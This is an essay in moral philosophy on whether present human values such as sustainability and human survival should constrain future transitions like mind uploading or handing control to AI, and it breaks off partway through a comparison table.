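# Should present human values limit long-term transitions and future forms of intelligence?

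## What it means to limit, freeze or release future values

People alive today may be able to influence what sort of minds run the world centuries from now and what those minds care about. Philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree about whether present values should limit how people use that influence. The three values most often proposed as limits are sustainability, the survival of humanity, and the preservation of intelligent life, whether or not it is human.

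Suppose engineers learn to copy a human mind safely into a computer. The copies live for thousands of years and enjoy their lives. They have little interest in raising children and do not much mind whether any biological humans remain. Nobody is forced to undergo the procedure, but more people choose it in each generation, and after three hundred years the last human dies of old age. Most people living at the start regard that ending as a disaster, but most of the minds living at the end do not. May the people at the start forbid the procedure? If so, may they forbid it permanently, so that their great-grandchildren could not lift the ban even after long thought? And if they forbid nothing, what will determine the outcome?

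There are options between holding later generations to present values and placing no limits on them. A limit can be firm without being permanent, and it can protect one thing while leaving nearly everything else open. Explaining how requires some definitions.

### Transitions, past and possible

A transition is a change after which the dominant minds, or the way society works, differ in kind from before. The usual benchmarks are the farming and industrial revolutions. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser used them to explain how large a change his foundation meant by the term. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars brought about. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial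 Intelligence* (2019) uses a similarly high threshold, under which mass surveillance would fall far short even though it might irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent. A change can therefore be too small to count as a transition and still be very hard to undo.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world economic product over the past two million years. He found three periods, dominated by hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, about every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry once fully under way. The actual figure when he wrote was nearer 15 years, which he attributed to a transition still in progress. If another jump of similar proportions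 came, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. That projection deserves little trust, because it rests on three earlier jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy, and the same method dates the next jump to 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The historical estimates are more reliable, though less so the further back they go.

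Humans remained in charge through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but their values changed a great deal. Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that each way of getting energy rewarded certain values. Small forager bands favoured equality and were ready to settle quarrels by violence. Farming societies favoured hierarchy and were less willing to use violence. Fossil-fuel societies have moved back towards equality and are even less willing to use violence. His explanation is open to dispute, and the book includes replies from critics. Even without that explanation, the contrast is a problem for anyone who wants to fix values permanently, since a lawgiver who did so in 3000 BC would have fixed hierarchy.

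Future transitions could also change the kinds of minds that exist. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) describes human enhancement, the use of technology to extend healthy life, sharpen the intellect or lift a person's usual mood. It also describes uploading, which would reproduce the detailed computational processes of a particular brain in a computer. An uploaded person could keep back-up copies and travel as a signal at the speed of light. Machine intelligence need not start from a human brain. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom accepts that people can reasonably disagree about which features of the human condition are fundamental, but he thinks a few qualify by almost any standard, including whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence.

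In this report, a successor is a mind or civilisation that takes humanity's place as the main shaper of the future. Replacement means that humanity ends and a successor continues. In a handover, humans deliberately give AI lasting authority over the direction of civilisation, and they may well survive. Bostrom is sympathetic to posthuman futures, but he rejects outright one kind of replacement, in which someone painlessly kills the existing six billion people and puts six billion similar people in their place. He objects to the involuntary deaths, so his objection does not apply to the mind-copying case, where nobody kills anyone.

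### Traits, values and procedures

A transition can put human traits at risk, or human values, or both. Traits are features of a creature, such as a lifespan of seventy or eighty years, the usual human senses, and a mood that tends to return to its usual level after good or bad news. Values are what the creature cares about. Either can change without the other. Someone who could see infrared and expected to live to five hundred might still love her friends and hate cruelty. The farmers in Morris's history had human bodies and brains, but their views on equality were roughly the opposite of what most people believe now.

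Bostrom builds an argument on this gap, using the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are exactly the things you would want to desire if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thought about them as clearly as you could. On that theory, present human values might already include ways of living open only to enhanced beings, even though nobody today can appreciate them. Exploring those ways of living would then not mean abandoning what people now care about.

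The argument depends heavily on the phrase "perfectly acquainted". People's idealised values (what they would value if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to reflect) may differ greatly from what they would say they value today, and nobody can check whether they do. A limit based on idealised values could therefore permit almost anything. People also sometimes value a trait for its own sake. If someone thinks that growing old is part of a good human life, abolishing old age takes away something she values, even if it leaves everything else alone.

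Values can also be substantive or procedural. Substantive values concern what the world should contain, such as living humans, wild forests or minds that feel joy. Procedural values concern how decisions and changes of mind should happen, for instance through free debate and without deceit. In the mind-copying story, humans may disappear without any procedural value being violated. A ruler who kept humanity going by censoring all discussion of copying would protect the substantive value but violate the procedural ones.

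### Lock-in, drift and guided change

*Value lock-in*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines the term roughly as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that steer the long-term future. *What is lock-in* compares definitions, including one from Stafforini and Vandermerwe on which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Another, from the physicist Jess Riedel, describes a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, in which an artificial general intelligence holds that power and its values never change.

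Values that very probably will not change are different from values that cannot change. Suppose people a hundred thousand years from now still condemn torture because each generation has thought about it afresh and reached the same view. If that was predictable all along, the condemnation of torture counts as locked in on the probability definition, but not on the stricter one, which requires that change be impossible. This case seems unobjectionable, because the worry about lock-in is that a later generation with good reasons to change course would be unable to.

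Value drift is change in prevailing values that nobody chose and no reasoning produced. Many writers use the term more loosely. The EA Forum, for example, applies it to any change in what a person or community values, including welcome changes such as growing wiser, which the narrower definition excludes. "Value change" is the better term for this broader category. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, uses it for changes that result from anything from schooling and personal shocks to pandemics and generational turnover.

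A society's values can change without anyone changing their mind. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) returns to an older account by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who counted the redistribution of values within a society as a form of value change, alongside their acquisition and abandonment. If devout families have six children each, other families have one, and children mostly take after their parents, a country grows more devout even though nobody's beliefs change.

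In *On Value Drift*, the historical trend in values looks to Hanson like a random walk, with no obvious limit on how far values can drift, and he expects drift to speed up whenever the economy does. (Morris's history fits a random walk badly, since in his account values follow the source of energy.) Stopping drift might take something like a world government, which Hanson considers too hard and too dangerous for now, so he counts drift among the possibly lamentable facts of life that people cannot yet change.

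Guided change is a middle course between lock-in and drift, in which values change by a process, or within limits, that present people can endorse. A man who gives up meat after years of arguing with his sister ends up with the same value as a man who gives it up because someone drugged him, but only the drugged man has a complaint. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* relies on a similar distinction. It argues that values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate while others are not, so the designers of AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Anyone who fears only manipulation will be drawn towards freezing values, which would prevent legitimate changes too. It is harder to say what a good process of change would look like and whether people could agree on one.

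### Four properties of a constraint

A constraint is a limit on which changes are acceptable. Two people who both insist that humanity must survive may have quite different constraints in mind. Their constraints can differ in what they bind, how strong they are, how long they last, and who may revise them.

A limit on the future can require a particular outcome, such as "There must always be humans," or a procedure, such as "No permanent change to the human species without a referendum." The referendum rule permits any change the voters accept.

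Constraints may differ in strength, working either as vetoes or as weights. Bostrom gives an example of a veto. He thinks humanity must avoid, whatever the sacrifice, a catastrophe that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Samuel Scheffler's 2015 lectures *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* make a good case for weights, building on an idea of the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that a utilitarian is indifferent between gaining something worth 5 units without losing anything and gaining something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5, since both add 5 overall. He thought sane people are not indifferent, because they care about the particular valuable things that already exist as well as about the total. Scheffler largely agrees, and adds that stronger reasons of other kinds can outweigh the reasons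 for preserving what we value. Applied to humanity, this means that a slightly better successor would not justify letting humans disappear, though a vastly better one might.

How long a rule lasts is a separate question from whether it can be revised, though the two are easily confused. A thirty-year moratorium that nobody can lift early is temporary but unrevisable, while a constitutional clause with no expiry date that a two-thirds vote can repeal is open-ended but revisable. Who can vote also matters. Uploaded minds with a vote could repeal a rule meant to stop them from replacing humans, but excluding them could leave a shrinking human minority governing everyone else.

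Take the instruction to keep a human population alive, and write it in four ways.

| Version | What it binds | Strength | How long it lasts | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on ending the human population | An outcome | Veto | For ever | Nobody |
| Rule with a demanding procedure for repeal | An outcome, plus the procedure for lifting the rule | Veto while in force | Until repeal | Voters, by three-quarters majorities in two ballots a century apart |
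| One weight among others | An outcome | Weight | As long as people care about it | Whoever is deciding at the time |
| No rule | Nothing | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Only the permanent ban freezes anything. It would require people in the year 5000 to keep a human population going even if they had studied the question for centuries and unanimously wanted to become something other than human. But the ban falls well short of a general value lock-in, because it freezes only that requirement, and religion, art, politics and most of morality could still change radically.

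Under the revisable rule, the same people could slowly get their way. Requiring two ballots a century apart would block changes driven by a fashion or a panic and allow those that reflect a settled conviction. But drafters can set the threshold so high that no real population would ever meet it, which would in effect ban the change.

The weight counts for a good deal in each decision, but other considerations can override it, just as a council can value an old forest and still build a road through it. If people come to care less about humanity for no particular reason, the weight shrinks too, and this drift will have removed the protection without anyone deciding that it should.

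Having no rule also freezes nothing, but it can still allow future options to be lost. Once the last humans are gone, later minds may have no way to bring them back. Extinction could close off that choice under a weight too. This is the main reason for wanting something stronger than a weight where a loss would be irreversible, but it does not by itself support a permanent ban.

### Four test futures

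Four imaginary futures make it easier to see what a proposed limit would permit.

1. Humans much like us, whose bodies, lifespans and concerns a person of today would recognise.
2. Altered descendants with other values, who came from us by birth, enhancement or uploading and do not care about much of what we care about.
3. Conscious machines and no humans. These machines have experiences, so things can go well or badly for them.
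4. A productive machine economy with no consciousness, in which factories, trade and research carry on and nobody experiences any of it.

A ban on ending the human population permits the future with humans much like us and forbids both the conscious machines and the unconscious economy. Treating those two alike ought to bother anyone who thinks a world full of good lives is better than a world with none. Whether the ban permits the altered descendants depends on whether they count as human. A rule that protects intelligent life would permit the conscious machines, and perhaps the unconscious economy too, if "intelligent" only means good at solving problems. A purely procedural rule, such as a requirement of free and informed consent, could in principle lead to any of the four futures.

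Calling one of these futures worse than another applies a moral standard, and philosophers disagree about where such standards come from. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone values, while anti-realists think moral standards ultimately depend on the attitudes of valuing beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, but its price of $1,000 would change if everybody thought it worth more. Realists think the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's composition, and some anti-realists think it is like the price. Other anti-realists deny that there are moral facts at all. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes and do not aim at truth, and error theorists hold that they aim at truth but are never true. An anti-realist need not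 think that every society is right by its own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a weaker definition of realism, which requires only that some moral claims are true. The stronger definition, on which their truth does not depend on what anyone values, is the relevant one for the altered descendants, because it allows that they, or we, could be mistaken by a standard that neither side made. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. By the count in Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, but those percentages do not show how many of the realists meant the stronger kind.

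## Sustainability as a limit on change

Governments already accept sustainability, at least on paper, as a limit on what one generation may do to the next. The idea goes back to a 1713 forestry treatise by Hans Carl von Carlowitz on sustainable yield, which means cutting timber no faster than the forest can replace it. The modern use comes mainly from *Our Common Future* (1987), the report of a United Nations commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. The report called development sustainable if it meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations" to meet theirs. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are based on that definition.

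The definition sets a low bar. Owe and Baum (2021) point out in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* that basic human needs amount to little more than food, clothing and shelter, so a society stuck at subsistence forever would satisfy the definition. They distinguish sustainability, a minimum standard of conduct towards the future, from optimisation, which means making the future as good as it can be. A limit on transitions needs only the minimum standard, because people can forbid a change that would leave their descendants destitute without knowing which future would be best.

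The economist Robert Solow set a higher standard in a 1991 lecture. He argued that we owe future people "a general capacity to create well-being", enough for them to live as well as we do. In his view, we cannot owe them any particular object or natural resource, because we do not know what people will want a century from now. A generation may therefore burn all the oil if it leaves behind enough machinery, science and schooling to make up for it.

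### How far machines can replace forests

Whether a generation can fairly use up natural resources and leave other capital in their place depends on how well one kind of capital can replace another. Capital here means any stock that helps people live well, including forests, clean air and skills as well as machines. Weak sustainability requires only that the total value of these stocks does not fall, so a country may clear its forests if it invests the proceeds in industry worth at least as much. Robert Solow and John Hartwick showed that, under certain conditions, a society could keep using up a non-renewable resource without its consumption ever falling if it invested the income from the resource in produced capital. Strong sustainability requires people to maintain certain natural stocks separately, on the ground that nothing manufactured can serve the same functions.

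Beckerman (1994), in *‘Sustainable Development’*, attacked both versions. He found strong sustainability morally unacceptable when it overrides everything else, because a government would then have to preserve the last habitat of an obscure beetle even if the same money could have saved children's lives. He argued that weak sustainability adds nothing to what economists were already doing, because maximising welfare over time takes account of losses to future people.

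Neither objection is decisive. A strong rule can forbid outright the destruction of a few stocks, such as a breathable atmosphere, and leave the beetle to be weighed against other things. A weak rule can forbid making one generation poor for the sake of larger gains to others, which welfare maximisation allows.

Beckerman has a stronger argument when he calls it irrational to demand that well-being never decline. Suppose three successive generations could have well-being of 10, 10 and 10, or of 12, 20 and 18. Every generation is better off on the second path, but the demand rules it out because the third generation is worse off than the second. A minimum of 10 would allow it. If sustainability is to limit transitions, it should therefore set a minimum level of well-being, since a large change may raise well-being to a level it would not otherwise have reached, then be followed by a temporary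 decline.

### The inclusive-wealth test

Economists have turned the weak version into a test that a statistician can run, at least in principle. Arrow, Dasgupta and Goulder's *Sustainability and the Measurement of Wealth* is part of a literature that extends ordinary growth accounting to natural resources and the environment. Dasgupta's *Green National Accounts* calls the resulting index comprehensive wealth, and notes that the World Bank had called it genuine wealth and Dasgupta's earlier work inclusive wealth.

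The test relies on shadow prices. The shadow price of a stock is the amount that one more unit of it would add to well-being, now and in the future. It can differ greatly from the market price. A wetland that nobody can sell has no market price, but if it protects a city from floods its shadow price may be high. Write ΔK for the change in a stock over a year and p for its shadow price. A path is sustainable, by this test, if

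p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + … + pₙΔKₙ ≥ 0

What people can achieve from now on depends on the stocks they hold. A small change in one stock alters their prospects by the size of the change times the stock's shadow price. Adding up these products over all the stocks gives the overall change in their prospects.

Suppose machines rise by 10 units in a year and forests fall by 6. If a unit of each has a shadow price of 1, the sum is 10 − 6 = +4 and the year counts as sustainable. If a unit of forest has a shadow price of 2 instead, the sum is 10 − 12 = −2 and the year does not. The result changes when the price of forest rises above about 1.67. The physical changes are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whose valuation sets the prices.

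Better science would narrow the disagreement, for instance by showing how much flooding the forest prevents. But part of the price reflects how much people care about forests, and hydrologists cannot measure how much people who do not yet exist will care. The non-cognitivist and the realist of the previous section might also disagree about whether a correct price exists.

Even a positive sum may not be enough. If 100 people share wealth of 100, and a year later 105 people share 104, wealth per person has fallen by about 1%. Economists therefore often apply the test to wealth per person. The formula also omits anything that changes people's prospects while the stocks stay the same, such as an approaching asteroid. Because it holds prices fixed, it works best for small changes. Clearing one wood in a well-forested country barely affects the value of the rest, but clearing nearly all of them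 makes the last one much more valuable. A transition to a different kind of mind would be a very large change, so the formula is poorly suited to judging it.

Another objection is that the usual calculation discounts future well-being, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. The total can therefore rise even as distant generations face ruin. *Accounting for Sustainability* argues that discounting is incompatible with sustainability and that the standard measure tracks short-term outcomes. It proposes a measure based on maximin, which seeks the highest level of well-being that every generation could have. Maximin can also accommodate strong sustainability if limits on particular stocks are added. It addresses the discounting problem, but someone must still decide what counts as well-being.

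### Plastic trees and changing preferences

There is a case for letting future people set the prices, since they will have to live with the results. But what they want will depend partly on what we leave them. In "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" (1973), Martin Krieger guessed that there was "very little wrong" with them. He thought that society shapes how people experience nature, and that artificial trees could give most people the feeling of experiencing it.

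In the example of the forests and machines, people who grew up among forests put the price at 2, so the clearance fails the test. Their grandchildren, who have known only plastic trees and are fond of them, put it at 1, and the same clearance passes. The grandchildren approve of the clearance partly because it shaped their tastes. If future approval is all that matters, a generation can justify almost any loss by making sure that later generations don't mind it.

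Zwarthoed's *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* reports that culture and education shape how much people want contact with nature. According to the biophilia hypothesis, people are instinctively attracted to living things because nature helped their ancestors survive, so this taste may be hard to change. The paper reports that the evidence better supports the opposite hypothesis, that nature provokes innate fears. Engineers who could redesign the mind would in any case face fewer obstacles to changing people's tastes than teachers do.

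Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, imagined people strolling contentedly on astroturf while electronic birds sang overhead. He could not help believing that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" if they did not miss the real thing. So he rejected the view that sustainability means keeping people's preferences satisfied. He also rejected guaranteeing later people a good life as we conceive it. People today disagree about what a good life is, and Barry thought it presumptuous and unfair to choose for those who come after. He concluded that we must leave them the opportunity to live good lives by their own conceptions.

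The lecture notes *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* list what this involves. Future people will need nutrition, clean water, clothing, housing, health care and education, whatever else they value. They should also be able to live in a world where nature is not wholly subordinated to consumers. But in Barry's view, earlier generations have not wronged future people who cause their own shortages by letting their population grow too large or squandering their inheritance.

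The requirement about nature seems to reflect what we happen to want. It is unclear why it should count as an opportunity worth keeping if later people could have something else instead. Barry admitted that the idea of open options needed more work, and Zwarthoed's paper takes it up. Counting options does not solve the problem, because a world without golden-cheeked warblers but with a vaccine against the common cold may offer just as many, and a simple count treats three dreadful options as equal to three excellent ones. Valuing a set of options by the one people like best makes satisfied preferences the standard again.

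Zwarthoed uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which is roughly the capacity to shape one's own life. Raz imagined a man trapped for life in a pit with enough food and water. The man can decide when to eat and sleep, but all his choices are trivial. On Raz's view, autonomous people need options varied enough to exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use. They need to be able to move about, use their senses, and engage their imagination, affections and mind. Zwarthoed argues that living plants and animals may be necessary to develop these capacities fully. The evidence includes a study in which students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors.

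That is weak support for keeping real trees. The studies compare people who have more contact with nature to people who have less, in a world where everyone has some, and a good enough artificial wood might have the same effect as the reserve. The general point about variety is stronger. It explains how contented people could still have been cheated, if their ancestors left them so few options that they could achieve nothing more than contentment.

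Raz's test has a gap when applied to a transition, however, because it refers to drives that *human beings* have, and someone who can edit preferences may also be able to edit drives. By this test, uploaded minds with no urge to move about would lose nothing in a world where they could not, so Krieger's problem applies to drives too. Zwarthoed's version partly answers this problem because it takes into account how people came to want what they want, as well as whether they get it. A woman who knew forests and preferred computing has formed that preference more freely than a mind whose designer removed the capacity to care about forests before it could choose.

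### Sustainable states and sustainable trajectories

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state, which can go on much as it is. On this view, sustainability is not always a reason to keep things roughly as they are. A trajectory can be safe even though none of its stages could last. For example, an airliner halfway through its take-off run will run out of runway if it keeps rolling at the same speed, so the pilot must brake in time or take off.

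Bostrom wanted humanity to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible, with as little risk of existential catastrophe as possible. He counted permanent stagnation as one such catastrophe, alongside extinction, so even a comfortable steady state could be catastrophic if it lasted for ever. He left the final goal open. Because we are so unsure what is ultimately worth having, he argued, it is valuable to keep, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. Bostrom's proposal would keep civilisation as a whole able to revise its aims, while Barry's concerned the freedom of individuals to choose among ways of life.

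Owe and Baum note that in about a billion years the warming and expanding Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. Life from Earth can last longer only if some advanced civilisation carries it into space. Sustainability over such a long period therefore cannot coherently forbid all enormous changes, because it requires at least one. This change is not urgent, given how distant the deadline is.

The argument is easy to abuse, because people can describe almost any depletion as necessary to reach a later stage. An inspector can check each year whether a forest is still standing, but checking a trajectory requires a forecast of where it leads. People who want to use up something irreplaceable on these grounds ought to show that the later stage is reachable and that they could not reach it with a smaller loss.

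Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes Bostrom's rule of giving priority to avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule is most compelling if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. But the future may fall between these extremes if different groups divide up its resources, since much of it could turn out well while the rest does not. Values, institutions and shares of resources might also become locked in during this century. A civilisation could then avoid every catastrophe on Bostrom's list and still be stuck with a mediocre arrangement. If the aim is to preserve the ability to steer the future, keeping civilisation running is not enough.

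### Sustaining more than humans

The Brundtland report was concerned with human generations, which Owe and Baum consider a moral error. They argue that the drive to live and flourish and the experience of pleasure and pain are not unique to humans, so there is no good reason to deny that any nonhuman matters for its own sake. They allow that a human life may sometimes count for more than a spider's. They also argue that a being's importance does not depend on when it exists, which extends concern to the very distant future.

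A survey of 82 publications on AI and sustainability found 56 that valued only humans for their own sake and 10 that also valued nonhumans; the other 16 were too unclear to classify. Seventy-four of the 82 gave no time scale. The sample came from the first pages of a search engine in September 2021, so the exact proportions mean little, but they suggest that writers in the field often use the word "sustainability" without deciding what they want to sustain or for how long.

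People who agree that nonhumans matter may disagree about which ones, as Owe and Baum do. One option is to include anything that can feel. *The ethics of sustainable AI* (2023) argues that theories of justice between generations should include sentient animals. Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, wants people who care about the long term to also consider environmental values more widely. These views can conflict. Someone who cares only about feeling might be delighted by an Earth covered entirely in computers running billions of happy uploaded minds, while someone who values ecosystems would see a disaster.

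The choice between human-centred and wider views may matter less over the next few centuries than it seems. Owe and Baum observe that both call for keeping civilisation intact, since only civilisation can take any of Earth's life beyond the planet. The views differ on whether humans or something else should then spread through space. Including nonhumans also makes the wealth test harder to apply, because a warbler cannot say what a forest is worth to it and people have to set that price on its behalf.

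### What a sustainability rule permits

The four test futures show how much depends on the version of the rule. The table assumes that each future is materially secure.

| Version of the rule | Humans much like us | Altered descendants | Conscious machines, no humans | Unconscious machine economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs (Brundtland) | Permitted | Permitted if they count as future generations | Not clearly forbidden | Not clearly forbidden |
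| Inclusive wealth | Permitted | Permitted, and easily so at their own prices | Permitted if the machines' well-being counts | No well-being from which to derive prices |
| Opportunities to live by different conceptions of the good (Barry) | Permitted if options stay varied | Permitted if options stay varied | Permitted only if the rule extends beyond humans | Nobody to have opportunities |
| Well-being of all sentient beings | Permitted if animals fare well too | Permitted if animals fare well too | Permitted if the machines fare well | Fails if the aim is to keep such well-being going |

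The Brundtland definition protects future people's ability to meet their needs, but it does not require that there be any future people. If the last humans freely decided to have no children, and left the forests and factories in good order, they would not compromise any later person's ability to meet their needs, because no later person would exist. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, close this gap by including human reproduction in what they call sustainable intergenerational existence. That adds a duty to keep humanity in existence, which needs its own defence.

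The wealth test gives an odder result for the unconscious economy. Measured at market prices, the economy would show strong growth. Shadow prices measure contributions to well-being, so if nobody has any well-being, every shadow price is zero. Measured wealth would then never decline, and the economy would pass the test every year. The test might not detect the original loss of all conscious life either, if the stocks of machines and forests stayed the same while it happened. The test measures whether people are maintaining the means of living well, and it assumes that somebody will be alive to use them.

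Within those limits, a sustainability rule can keep options open for future people without requiring them to share present preferences. They can inherit a forest, for example, without having to like forests. Zwarthoed makes a similar point about buildings, noting that a generation that inherits churches can turn them into libraries. Present people must still decide which options are worth the expense, which takes some judgement about what matters but can require much less than a full account of how to live.

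In the mind-copying story, such a rule might require the uploaded minds to keep some land habitable and to preserve seeds, human genetic material and the knowledge needed to raise a child. They could go on thinking biological life pointless, but they would have the means to bring it back if they changed their minds. But if their interest in human life had faded for no good reason, the rule would not revive it, and the seeds and genetic material might stay in storage forever.

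## The survival of humanity, and what would count as survival

A sustainability rule protects what future people will inherit, but gives no reason to ensure that there are any future people. The obvious reason is that extinction would kill everyone. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many horribly and too young. The difference is that other people will outlive them.

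Some philosophers explain why human survival matters by counting the flourishing lives that a long future could hold. Others think that humanity is itself valuable and that we should conserve it. Counting lives gives humans no special protection, because if other kinds of minds could live more good lives with the same resources, counting lives would favour them. Anyone who wants human survival to limit a transition therefore needs an argument beyond the number of good lives.

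### Arguments for keeping humanity going

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1980) thought earlier ethics had always taken the presence of people for granted. Kant, for example, told us to act only on principles we could will as universal laws without contradicting ourselves. Jonas pointed out that we can, without contradiction, imagine humanity ending, or present people sacrificing the existence of later people for their own happiness. He proposed a new imperative, addressed mainly to governments, requiring the effects of our actions to be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

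Jonas thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, because without people nobody would have obligations at all. This is hard to accept, because if we knew that every future life would be torment, few of us would think we had a duty to ensure that more people were born.

Jonas admitted that only metaphysics could support the imperative, and near the end of the lecture he said that he was stuck, because modern science had eroded the foundations for norms. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, traces three attempts to supply a foundation. In one, Jonas reasoned that economies exist because humans must eat and because they have children, so economic activity must not destroy the possibility of economic life in the future. Tiarsmith replies that twenty male sailors shipwrecked on an island could own land and trade with no prospect of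 children. A more ambitious attempt holds that nature contains value and that science has merely left it out.

Tiarsmith thinks Jonas's case is untenable as it stands but that its conclusion can be saved. On his view, nobody can consistently hold that a moral principle is objectively binding and be neutral about whether anyone will exist to follow it. This claim seems to need more argument. The duty to keep promises binds everyone who has made one, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make promises so that promising will continue. A person could likewise think that morality binds whoever exists without requiring that there always be someone to follow it.

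Another of Jonas's arguments does not depend on metaphysics. He observed that our power to act now exceeds our power to foresee and judge, and he took this ignorance as a reason for restraint. It is a good reason to be careful with anything irreversible. But later people may know more, so the argument supports a limit that they could then lift.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) starts from what people already care about. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks you to imagine that you will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He expects that you would lose confidence in the point of much of what you do. In his other scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile, no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years, and the last people will die of natural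 causes. He thinks this prospect would also be deeply demoralising, although we are fairly calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that in some very basic respects our own survival matters less to us than the survival of strangers (reproduced in Pomona College's *Do We Care About the Afterlife?*, 2023).

The philosopher Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, doubts that comparison. It would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to us than our friends do, even though we could not value anything without it either. He proposes a fairer test in which everyone you love is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them, but if you do, a device will wipe out humanity after they have all died natural deaths. It is not obvious that most people would leave them there. Johnston also thinks that once you consider how many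 strangers the future contains, the cases become too strange for our reactions to be much use.

Two commentators on the lectures, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, made the different point that if the end of humanity would ruin my life, I have a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue. Johnston adds that a few more generations might be enough to satisfy that reason. Handfield likewise argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour a quicker end, which would leave our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict between the two.

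This weakens Scheffler's argument as a limit on slow transitions. In the mind-copying story, nobody faces a world without successors. A composer alive in the last human century can expect an audience of uploaded minds, provided they still care about music. The expectation that somebody will carry on the things she values sustains her, and it may not matter to her whether they are biologically human. Johnston suspects that the argument also requires a certain sort of future. A galaxy of warring Mafia families would give the composer little comfort, even if all their members were human.

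Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. His argument does not depend on how anyone feels. Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’* that Frick finds this value in capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. His view explains why it might be better for humanity to last than for the same number of people to live all at once and then die out. Cherishing a thing gives us reason to preserve it, without committing us to wanting more instances of it.

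Finneron-Burns thinks Frick's argument for preserving humanity fits the Great Sphinx of Giza better than it fits humanity, because humans die. Humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if someone keeps planting trees. Respecting its value would therefore commit us to creating some new people, though how many is unclear. Frick also says that the reason to preserve humanity is a reason to keep it flourishing, so his argument would not support Jonas's demand to carry on in misery.

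### Whom extinction would wrong

In an earlier paper, *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns used contractualism to ask who could object to extinction. Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. She argued that people who are never born cannot reject anything, and that the loss of civilisation, apart from its effects on people, is not a loss to anyone in particular. The remaining grounds for objection are what existing people would suffer, such as pain, early death, grief and the collapse of their projects. On this view, if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody minded, extinction would wrong no one.

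On this view, the people in the mind-copying story who are horrified by the end of humanity have a complaint, but others can weigh it against the freedom of those who want to be copied. The complaint disappears if later generations are no longer horrified.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object to Finneron-Burns's and Frick's assumption that possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. If they are right, possible people might have a claim to life, though it is unclear why only *human* ones would. On Frick's position, there can be a reason to prevent extinction even if the assumption is true. Similarly, someone who smashes the last copy of a great symphony that nobody wanted to hear may wrong nobody, but still have had a reason not to smash it.

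### Species, descent and culture

People can agree with Jonas that "genuine" human life should continue, or with Frick that humanity should flourish, and still disagree about whether humanity has survived. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". Terminal extinction means that our species disappears for good, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. A person who fears only final extinction could therefore welcome a transition that causes terminal extinction.

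There are at least three things people might want to keep: the biological species, an unbroken line of descent, and a continuing culture or set of values. Finneron-Burns and Frick describe cases in which some of these survive without the others. In one, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, which ends science, art and complex language, but people go on living. In another, each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed.

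| What must survive | Gradual enhancement | The virus | Generations with no memory | Uploading of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Ends eventually, on no exact date | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| A line of descent | Survives | Survives | Survives | Depends on whether copying is descent |
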